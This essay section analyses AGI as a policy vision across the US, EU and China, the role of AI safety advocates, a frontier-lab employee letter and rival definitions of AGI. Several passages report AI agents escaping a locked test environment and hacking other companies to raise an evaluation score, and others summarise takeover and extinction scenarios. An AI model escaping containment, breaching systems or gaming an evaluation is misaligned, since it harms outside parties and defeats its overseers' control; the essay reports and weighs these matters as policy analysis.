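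*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence". If they did, Chinese officials did not adopt the term in the English versions they released. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' texts. The text from China's State Council describes the two countries' agreement as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with a channel for "AI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, also refers only to artificial intelligence.

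Trump made the term "super intelligence" official in the United States with an executive order on September 29. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Jennifer Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy lawyers and compliance staff, explains that federal agencies must use "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows, but don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. For now, the new term covers exactly the systems that federal law already calls AI. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition that Congress could enact.

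The existing legal definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Under the order, the term "super intelligence" would therefore include even a program that a bank uses to score loan applications.

This makes word counts a misleading way to study policy. A count of "super intelligence" in federal documents would rise sharply after September 2026 even if nobody in government had changed their mind about the technology. The count would also be unreliable because some agencies still write "AI", as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December.

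The new name may still have some effect as a public performance. Trump told reporters that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", and the White House has launched a competition in which children explore "super intelligence". The children who enter will be rehearsing a relationship with a technology whose name suggests it already surpasses them, much as the Rwandan schoolchildren acted out a future with computers. A survey could test whether this makes them expect more from AI.

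Recent events explain the dialogue well enough. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, and ChinaTechNews reports that the agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Whatever they think about AGI, two nuclear powers have good reason to want a way to tell each other when an AI agent has escaped its operators.

### The European Union

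Fairly early on, Europe's leaders took up the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In her State of the Union speech of September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out a one-sentence statement by AI developers and researchers that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. She then praised the EU's AI Act as a model for the world, proposed an international panel of experts like the one on climate change, and offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's public supercomputers. The last offer would be an odd response to extinction risk alone, and suggests that she also expected AI to be very good for Europe. The speech fits Jasanoff's view that fears about a technology attach to an existing hope.

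The warning can't have prompted the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared three documents to find out what future the EU's officials had in mind. These were the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019; the AI Act, which became law in 2024; and the 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. They read each document closely and coded passages under eight headings, including the future it presents as desirable, the actors it makes responsible, its references to global competition, and whether AI appears as a problem or a solution. They took the headings from the theory of imaginaries but also looked for patterns they had not expected.

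The EU's 2019 expert group wanted Europe to be "the home and leader of cutting-edge and ethical technology". The experts said developers, regulators and citizens shared responsibility, asked companies to consider the environment, and warned that no code of ethics could replace ethical reasoning. The AI Act describes AI as "a tool for people" that can benefit almost every part of society, from farming to justice. It sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and puts most duties on "providers and deployers". Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies write their own safety frameworks, decide how much risk is acceptable and document each model in a report, while the Commission's AI Office supervises.

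Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that trust in AI now depends on paperwork instead of public debate, and that the largest technology companies help govern what they sell. They call the underlying vision technosolutionist because it treats social problems as technical ones. They also classify the phrase "human-centric AI" as "political bullshit" because nobody specifies which humans are at the center.

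Some of this may come from comparing different kinds of documents. An ethics guideline naturally discusses values, and a compliance code is bound to be full of procedures, so a change from one to the other needn't mean that officials changed their vision. Oleart and Flores Moleón acknowledge that the documents aren't equivalent, but they still describe a single trajectory that the Act "culminates", although the Act came before the Code. They also say that the EU presents AI as inevitable. That is true of AI in general but hard to reconcile with the Act's bans, since legislators who forbid a use of AI evidently think that people can do without it.

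Comparing the Commission's own proposals of 2021 and 2025 would help, because they are documents of the same kind. The second, the Digital Omnibus, would loosen parts of the AI Act. Oleart and Flores Moleón discuss it only in their conclusion, where they argue that it accelerates the old approach instead of breaking with it.

None of the quoted passages from the three documents mentions AGI. The EU's AI Act uses the similar term "general-purpose AI" for something different: models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the ones behind today's chatbots. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for these models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT made them one of the most contested parts of the law. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.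 The rules are based almost entirely on observed capabilities and a measure of computing power.

The Code also requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control, which means that people could no longer direct or stop a model. This provision is harder to explain without expectations about more powerful systems, because in 2025 loss of control was mostly a worry about future models. Oleart and Flores Moleón don't discuss it, although it is probably where ideas about AGI have most influenced a European rule. After the events of 2026, a regulator could justify the same provision by pointing to incidents.

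The European Commission wrote in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 that the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", with systems "matching human capabilities". The plan also promoted AI gigafactories, very large computing centers for training such models, for which the Commission hoped to raise €20 billion. A month later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She said they now expected this in 2026, and used the forecast to argue for a budget that could adapt faster.

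This is the best European evidence that officials link AGI to funding. It is less certain that AGI changed the amount. Oleart and Flores Moleón point out that the same plan refers to an "AI race" in which Europe risks falling behind the United States and China. The Commission also wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology. Either motive could justify the gigafactories on its own. Finding out whether expectations of AGI made the Commission ask for more money would require the plan's drafts and internal calculations.

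### The dispute over China

The American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI assumed that China was racing to build it too, but analysts disagree about whether China is. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the race "a powerful, yet misleading narrative" and argues that Beijing's strategy prioritizes long-term development, while American companies pursue superintelligence. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from the Washington-based Jamestown Foundation, describes AGI as a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning.

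Much of the disagreement concerns the same documents. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a policy called "AI+" to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public administration. Its most specific targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet these targets without AI that comes close to human ability across all tasks, which supports the view that Beijing mainly wants applications.

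Jamestown interprets the policy as making "applied AGI" a benchmark for modernization, because the policy relies on agents and large general models. But the passages it quotes do not use the Chinese term for AGI, and Jamestown itself calls the capabilities "AGI-adjacent". It interprets Xi's speeches similarly. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's "uncharted zones", which according to Jamestown "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for China to seize the advantage in AI, but the official account of the session also stressed applications, so analysts can find support for either priority in it.

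Other national texts do use the term. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed mathematical models and theory for "data-driven general artificial intelligence" as research topics. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, said the country should attach importance to developing general artificial intelligence. This was five months after ChatGPT's release, when people in China were also using the term for large language models.

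The Chinese term 通用人工智能 literally means "general artificial intelligence", but it can also be translated as "general-purpose AI". If Chinese officials mean only the latter, American analysts may be wrong to read the term as an ambition to build AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reject this explanation. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, they say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel's, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue "GAI".

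The evidence is strong enough to rule out a simple mistranslation. It doesn't show what a particular official means by "AGI", because English speakers also use the term for anything from a good chatbot to a machine that surpasses every scientist. It also doesn't show how much AGI matters compared with other goals, since an official who means exactly what OpenAI means by AGI could still spend most of the budget on factory robots.

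Jamestown's best evidence comes from local governments. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, was a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. He was to work toward "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people. The institute opened more than two years before ChatGPT, so the success of chatbots can't explain it. Without the idea of AGI, the city might have funded another AI institute, but probably not one with this name and task.

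Later measures are more ambiguous. In May 2023 Beijing's city government adopted a policy for promoting general artificial intelligence, which directs officials to explore new paths to AGI through robots and systems modeled on the brain. Most of its other measures, such as pooling computing power, preparing training data and funding research on large models, would also make sense if the city only wanted a stronger chatbot industry. Anhui province ran a three-year plan for general AI and a national competition with over 300 teams, offering some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects to the province. This looks like ordinary local economic development with AGI as a fashionable label. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a program that divided AGI research into subfields, including AI for science, AI with a physical body and AI inspired by the brain. The idea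 of AGI may at least have affected which research Shanghai supported.

The two sides of the dispute are less opposed than their titles suggest. National leaders have set measurable goals for using AI, and some cities and institutes are openly trying to build AGI. Jamestown considers these parts of one strategy, in which applications earn money and political support while research secures technology that foreigners can't withhold. This is a reasonable account of Chinese AI policy, but it would support the claim that AGI is central only if the government gave up something else for it, for instance by moving scarce chips from industry to AGI research.

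### Who shapes the visions

Governments don't produce these visions alone. *Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, examines who takes part, using 40 interviews with experts from industry, government, universities and other fields in the United States, Germany and China.

In the United States, technology companies have the most influence, partly because they fund many of the researchers and advocacy groups who might otherwise oppose them. People also often move between companies, research and advocacy, and some interviewees weren't sure whether they were speaking for an employer or themselves. German visions come from a more mixed group of officials, industry associations and civil society organizations, who argue about how far regulation helps or hinders the country. In China, the party-state sets the direction and companies follow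 its incentives. One interviewee there was advised that he might as well stay abroad if his business wasn't about AI.

The Chinese interviews are the weakest part of the comparison, because independent organizations working on AI are rare in China and the journalists the researchers approached declined to take part. Those who agreed departed from official optimism, complaining about investors who chase quick profits, dependence on foreign chips, and state support that favors large companies over small, inventive teams. They also admired OpenAI for its innovation and the EU for its privacy law.

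Richter found only one vision in all three countries, a race for AI, though people in each gave it a different purpose. Americans talked about staying dominant, Germans about keeping Europe sovereign and relevant, and Chinese interviewees about a superpower that keeps stumbling. All of them feared being left behind. Companies benefit from this fear because they can ask for money or lighter regulation in the name of national competition. Appeals to this competition would work equally well if nobody had proposed AGI, and they account for much of the policy in Washington and Brussels that mentions AGI in passing.

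AGI can nevertheless change the kind of race people imagine. Competition over AI in general is like competition over cars or chemicals, where a country that falls behind can catch up and several can prosper at once. The American commissioners wrote of "acquiring" AGI, as if it were a single thing that one country could have first. On that view, second place may be worth very little, and a crash program makes much more sense than it would for ordinary industrial policy. Congress had the proposal for such a program when it wrote the defense act for 2026, but chose a steering committee instead.

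## Where AI safety advocates stand in the shared vision

The extinction warning that Ursula von der Leyen read out in 2023 came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and many leading AI researchers and executives had signed it. Such groups want to keep advanced AI from escaping human control. Several scholars argue that they help to sustain the vision of AGI, even though they appear to oppose it.

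The argument combines three claims about AI safety advocates: they share the companies' belief that machines smarter than people are on the way, their warnings make AI seem more powerful than it is, and the danger gives them authority because a government that takes it seriously needs experts on it. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, people who campaigned against the hydrogen bomb agreed with its designers that it would work, but they weren't promoting it.

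### What advocates and companies both believe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is among the most pessimistic of the advocates. In the public statement *The Problem*, MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 percent unless governments step in aggressively and soon. Yet their picture of the technology resembles Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses". They ask readers to imagine "a small nation populated entirely by brilliant human scientists" working at 10,000 times human speed, which would give them nearly 200 years of thinking time every week. Like Amodei, MIRI's leaders concede that experiments would slow the scientists down. They disagree with him mainly about whether the AI would be on humanity's side.

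Some people have supported both warnings about AGI and efforts to build it. Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, and was an early investor in DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025).

The belief is older than the AGI companies, though, so it wasn't always a way to promote them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable.

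*Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), a University of Antwerp working paper, traces how the warnings and the hopes became connected. Mollie Gleiberman was then a doctoral student, and the paper is a draft chapter of a larger study. She argues that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has supported much AI safety work, is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism", the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In her account, the main tactic is what Vincent Mosco called inoculation, in which promoters admit a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack.

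Her evidence comes largely from the movement's own documents. In 2002 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told donors that creating superintelligence was the most effective way it knew to do good with money. The same year James Hughes, a prominent transhumanist, advised his colleagues that they would win more support if they focused on safety and accepted a role for government.

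In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that colonizing our part of the universe one second sooner would make room for more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should still prioritize preventing extinction over speeding up colonization, because extinction would rule out colonization entirely. In this argument, the fear of extinction depends on the hope of colonizing space, much as Jasanoff would expect. But extinction would be bad even without counting future people, since it would kill everyone alive.

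The documents establish that the warnings and the hopes developed in the same circle. They are weaker evidence that the warnings were a disguise. Hughes was one transhumanist giving advice, and the documents don't show that Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, was following it. People who set out to build a superintelligence and then spent years studying how to control one could have changed their minds.

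These explanations predict different behavior. Someone who admits a danger only to protect a project should keep promoting the project. Anthropic seems from the outside to fit that pattern fairly well, because it publishes warnings of catastrophe while building some of the most capable models in the world. MIRI doesn't fit, because it now wants a worldwide ban on the technology it once raised money to create.

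### Whether warnings make AI seem more powerful

The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio has attended AGI conferences as a skeptic, which he compares to going to a service in someone else's church. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) describes the people he met there as well-meaning experts, but he objects to their vocabulary. People who call a program's false answer a system failure will trust the program less, while those who call it deception or scheming credit the program with a mind, which he thinks preserves its "promise of power and utility".

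Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that companies developing AI can be certain of attention from politicians, journalists and the public if they announce that AI might get out of control.

Neither Salvaggio nor Bareis and his colleagues measured how audiences respond. A researcher could do so by giving one group of readers a warning about extinction, another a report about ordinary software errors, and a third nothing, then asking how capable they think today's AI is and whether they would let it do their taxes. The extinction warning might well make readers think AI is more capable but trust it less with their taxes, which would help support the vision of AGI but hurt sales.

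A warning misleads people only if it makes AI seem more powerful than it is. Salvaggio wrote in October 2025 that he found AI "hopelessly stupid". Nine months later, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and also hacked into at least one other company to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Salvaggio's question about vocabulary still applies, because people can describe the incident as a failure of containment or as a plot by machines. But someone who had warned in 2025 that AI agents might break out and attack other companies would not have been exaggerating.

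### Jasanoff on extinction

Sheila Jasanoff raised a different problem in April 2024, in the Harvard Gazette podcast episode *'Harvard Thinking': Is AI friend or foe?* She said that people keep linking AI with extinction but offer "very little specificity about the pathways" that would lead there. She wondered whether they imagined AI taking over nuclear arsenals or displacing the human capacity to think. AI's promises seemed much more specific to her, and after decades of studying risk, she was troubled by the imbalance. A vague threat can add to a technology's mystique without helping people know what to guard against.

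Advocates can reply that they have published detailed pathways. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a takeover in stages. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, goes through events almost month by month, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. MIRI gives several routes to extinction. A superintelligence might use up the resources people live on, or remove humanity as a potential rival. It might also multiply its machinery so fast that waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI expects it to favor tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and spread much faster than anything on a human scale.

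MIRI also writes that predicting the specifics "seems impossible today", but doesn't think this weakens its case. It compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. You can be sure you will lose to Stockfish without knowing which moves it will make.

The comparison with Stockfish supports less than MIRI wants it to. We are confident about Stockfish because it has won a huge number of games under fixed rules, but there is no record of past conflicts with a superintelligence, and more detailed stories can't supply one. Each added detail makes it less likely that events will unfold exactly as described, so Jasanoff's request for specificity is a poor test of whether extinction is likely, though a better test of whether a warning is useful. An official who is told only that AI may kill everyone doesn't know whether to start with the companies that make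 DNA to order or the computers that control missiles.

Jasanoff says in the same conversation that talk of a technology's promise tends to drown out talk of its dangers, at least in America, and that societies invest less in brakes than in accelerators. On this point she is closer to the advocates than to critics who think warnings of extinction already get too much attention.

### How warnings confer authority

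Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published the most direct study of the advocates as a group in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) discusses that issue and its editors' concerns about industry influence.

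Ahmed and her colleagues examined four ways the AI safety community forms and passes on its ideas, according to a summary by Princeton's center for technology policy (CITP): online forums and career advice, forecasting, research on AI safety, and prize competitions. They illustrate the process with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. Thousands of such choices would place members of the community in companies, universities and policy organizations, where they can keep influencing what others think about AI.

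This explains how a belief could travel from a few websites to governments in about 20 years. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also recruit students, make projections and award prizes, so these activities don't show that the belief is unfounded or that the community is unusual. The community's isolation may be more distinctive. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. Even so, *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found more opposition to the community's standard views than expected.

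Bareis, Ackerl and Heil looked for the same authority in academic writing. In September 2024, they searched two large scholarly databases for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of the researchers read each one. They wanted to know how the papers define AI, how they estimate the timing and likelihood of disaster, and what they assume about the society in which it would happen.

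Many of the papers present AI as a competitor to humanity, and many move from AI to AGI without defining AGI. Probability estimates are very common, and one paper gives a 5 percent chance of AGI within a few years. Bareis and his colleagues argue that such numbers look precise and impartial, and so turn "authors" into "experts" who seem able to calculate the future. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics that any future AI would depend on.

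It is fair to criticize a made-up number, but an author who instead writes that AGI is "quite possible" soon is also making a forecast, and nobody can ever show that it was wrong. A number gives an author unearned authority mainly when readers can't see the reasoning behind it.

The 81 papers also poorly represent the warnings that governments hear. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, which they excluded to focus on the most carefully checked work. Few officials are likely to have read one paper they included, which proposes creating humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs".

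They are less careful about politics. They write that Peter Thiel's and Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential risk agenda "into the center of US policymaking", but Andreessen is one of that agenda's best-known opponents.

Their better examples show that advocates have real but limited influence. The European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, who has repeatedly warned about human extinction, to help lead the drafting of its code for general-purpose AI. But Bengio was already one of the most cited scientists in the world, so his warnings probably draw more authority from his reputation than they add to it. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models and accept liability for catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

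Bareis and his colleagues also worry that attention to extinction takes resources away from addressing present harms, such as the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. This could happen, since officials have limited time, but it doesn't have to. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, studies misuse and bias as well as the loss of control over AI.

### Three manifestos compared

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) apply the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary to AI safety advocates and two groups that oppose them. They compare one text for each group on four dimensions. MIRI's *The Problem* represents the advocates, who warn of existential risk. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The third text is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which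 concentrates on harms that AI is already causing.

| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future it hopes for | Humanity survives | Growth and abundance without limit | Technology serves marginalized communities |
| Social order | Governments cooperate to control AI | Free markets reward people who build | Communities share in research and are paid for it |
| Science and technology | Capable of great progress or extinction | Able to solve any material problem | Political, and sometimes better not built |
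| What people can do | Halt development worldwide | Remove the obstacles to innovation | Organize, and refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are determinist, meaning they present the future of AI as already fixed. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic".

This is hard to reconcile with what MIRI wrote. A fatalist thinks nothing people do will change the outcome, but MIRI argues in the last part of its text that catastrophe "can be averted". It wants an international ban on developing superintelligence and tight control over the hardware needed to build it. MIRI warns that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, but people can accept that warning and still believe that nobody will build one.

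Oldenburg and Papyshev recognize that MIRI thinks disaster can be avoided, but they still classify its account as determinist because it treats disaster as almost certain unless people adopt MIRI's solution. Nearly every warning has this form, including a doctor's warning that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics. If predicting disaster unless people change course is enough to make an account determinist, the label doesn't distinguish people who think disaster is inevitable from people who have a plan to prevent it.

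MIRI comes close to determinism about what would happen after someone built a superintelligence. It thinks human-level AI would probably lead quickly to something far beyond it, and that the outcome would be the same whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship built it. According to MIRI, nobody would control a superintelligence. "You don't thereby 'have' an ASI," it writes, using an abbreviation for artificial superintelligence; "rather, the ASI has you." Oldenburg and Papyshev partly miss MIRI's position, because they attribute to it the view that whoever controls a superintelligence would gain immense power for a while.

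Their criticism that MIRI offers a stark choice between a halt and extinction is fairer. MIRI rejects waiting for clearer evidence, oversight by the United States and a few allies, and a crash program to make superintelligence safe. It gives reasons for rejecting each, which readers can dispute, but it leaves very few options between a halt and disaster.

MIRI's idea of an "off switch" is to track the relevant hardware and agree on procedures in advance, so that governments could shut down or ban AI projects if they decided to. According to openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building one wouldn't shut down all AI development. It would give governments the ability to impose strict limits "should there be the political will", a condition that assumes the future isn't already settled.

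### Asking for a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that over 50,000 people endorsed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right. Demanding a ban is an odd way to promote a technology, so the statement fits the phrase "resistance against the undesirable" in Jasanoff's shorter definition much better than it fits the idea of advertising.

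But the signatories wanted the ban to last only until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". MIRI also leaves open the possibility of building it one day. Many advocates therefore oppose how companies are pursuing the AGI future but keep some hope for that future. Requiring public buy-in would also give the public a say in what gets built, which Sam Altman and Amodei don't offer in their 2024 essays.

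Companies can use warnings to their advantage whatever the authors intended, as OpenAI has done, though those warnings can still be true. Advocates have also noticed companies doing this. MIRI writes that the industry's work on controlling superintelligence often seems to be a "fig leaf to ward off regulation".

### The letter from company employees

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the full text in *Frontier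 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list of signatories, lists 1,134 people who had signed by that evening. Willison (2026) puts the number at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on workforce sizes estimated from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

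All three claims about safety advocates seem to apply to these people. They share the builders' premises because they build AI themselves. In their letter, they told the public that AI might soon improve itself, which makes the technology sound very powerful. The letter made news because of their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so neither can have considered it much of a threat.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that many of them "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

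However, the letter could also express sincere fear. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down but refuse to do so alone because its rivals would move ahead. Its employees would then have good reason to ask a government for rules that bind everyone. The employees had also just seen a serious failure. Axios reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its own training, and that Altman later said the pace of AI development might have to change. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names, which would be strange if they saw the letter as publicity for their employers, though some may value their privacy.

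A better test of sincerity is whether the companies later accept burdensome rules. Amodei has since proposed a law that would restrict Anthropic along with its competitors, which is some evidence that he was sincere. It is little evidence of the sincerity of the other signatories, who had different reasons for signing.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree, and the comments Mowshowitz collected support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague known as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy that people would share with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". Gao and Carroll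 sound like part of a resistance, while viemccoy holds a very grand vision of AI.

Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the letter's sharpest critics, went through it clause by clause. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it assumes that AI is a wonderful thing that needs a little extra care. An STS scholar could have made the same criticism. Soares would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred this version, but thought that many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop". The word "pace" was vague enough that people who feared the end of humanity and people who hoped for a pantheon could both sign.

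## Whether AGI fits the definition of an imaginary

A vision can meet part of Jasanoff's 2015 definition without meeting all of it. In *The voyages of concepts*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan points out that visions can differ greatly in how far people hold them collectively, build them into institutions and perform them in public. He questions whether visions that differ this much are the same kind of thing.

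AGI partly fits the definition. Its promoters perform it in public and tie it closely to science and technology. It is firmly established in the institutions of the AI industry but less so in governments. The hardest condition to judge is whether people hold the vision collectively, because they don't agree on what AGI is.

### Rival definitions of AGI

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compared definitions of AGI and human-level AI and found that they differ on eight dimensions. For instance, some definitions require a body, while others cover only mental work. Some depend only on what a system can do, while others also require it to think as people do. Most treat intelligence as skill in reaching whatever goals a system has, but a definition could also require the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing.

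The proposed tests for AGI are just as varied. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted to measure the share of ordinary paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A machine could pass one of these tests and fail the others, and each test suggests a different role for machines in society.

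Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that nobody can choose between such definitions on technical grounds alone. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so calling a behavior intelligent is partly a way of approving of it. OpenAI's definition, for example, counts only "economically valuable work", which excludes unpaid work such as looking after a sick parent.

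Whether AGI already exists can depend on how it is defined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked the claim against five families of definitions and against the view that the term "AGI" has too little meaning for anyone to judge the claim.

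| What the definition counts | Were the AI systems of 2024–2025 AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on many cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Replacement of human labor | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Level on a scale of performance and breadth | No |
| Results on tests of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Nothing, because the term is too empty | No verdict |

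Aguilera Briones did the sorting and scoring alone, so another researcher might fill in the table differently. Some of the answers are also probably out of date. The evidence on learning new skills included a contest on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the best entry of 2025 scored 24 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher on a newer test in the same series. Better models can change whether a given definition is met, but researchers still have to choose which definition to use.

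Forecasts depend on the definition of AGI. In a survey of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Many people would call either of these AGI, so someone planning a career would want to know which one a forecaster meant.

Whoever sets the definition therefore decides when people can say AGI has arrived, which could move share prices or trigger regulation. Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, and who has the authority to verify or revise it. Microsoft and OpenAI faced some of these questions when they agreed to let an independent panel verify AGI, an arrangement they later dropped.

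### Attempts to measure AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score to replace arguments about what counts as AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Following a theory that underlies most major intelligence tests, it divides human cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, mathematics and visual processing, each worth 10 percent of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

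The paper has 33 authors, who disagree about much else. They include Gary Marcus, who denies that AGI is imminent, Eric Schmidt, who hopes it will solve climate change, and Yoshua Bengio, who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. People can evidently agree on what AGI is while disagreeing about whether it is near or whether they want it.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same theory but penalizes uneven results, because a person with an extreme weakness in one area usually has trouble functioning. It replaces the simple average with a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are a model's scores in the ten areas, each as a fraction of full marks, then

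AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 percent. When p is 0.5, it scores 49 percent. As p approaches 0, so does its score, because GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories. More testing won't settle whether a brilliant mathematician who forgets every conversation is generally intelligent, because the answer depends on what we value.

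A perfect score would also mean much less than AGI's promoters promise. Hendrycks and his colleagues leave out physical skills and specialized economic know-how, and they say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A system could reach 100 percent without curing a disease or making anyone richer. Their definition makes AGI easier to check for because it leaves out the society AGI is supposed to bring about, but an imaginary has to include that society.

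### How a loose term helps people cooperate

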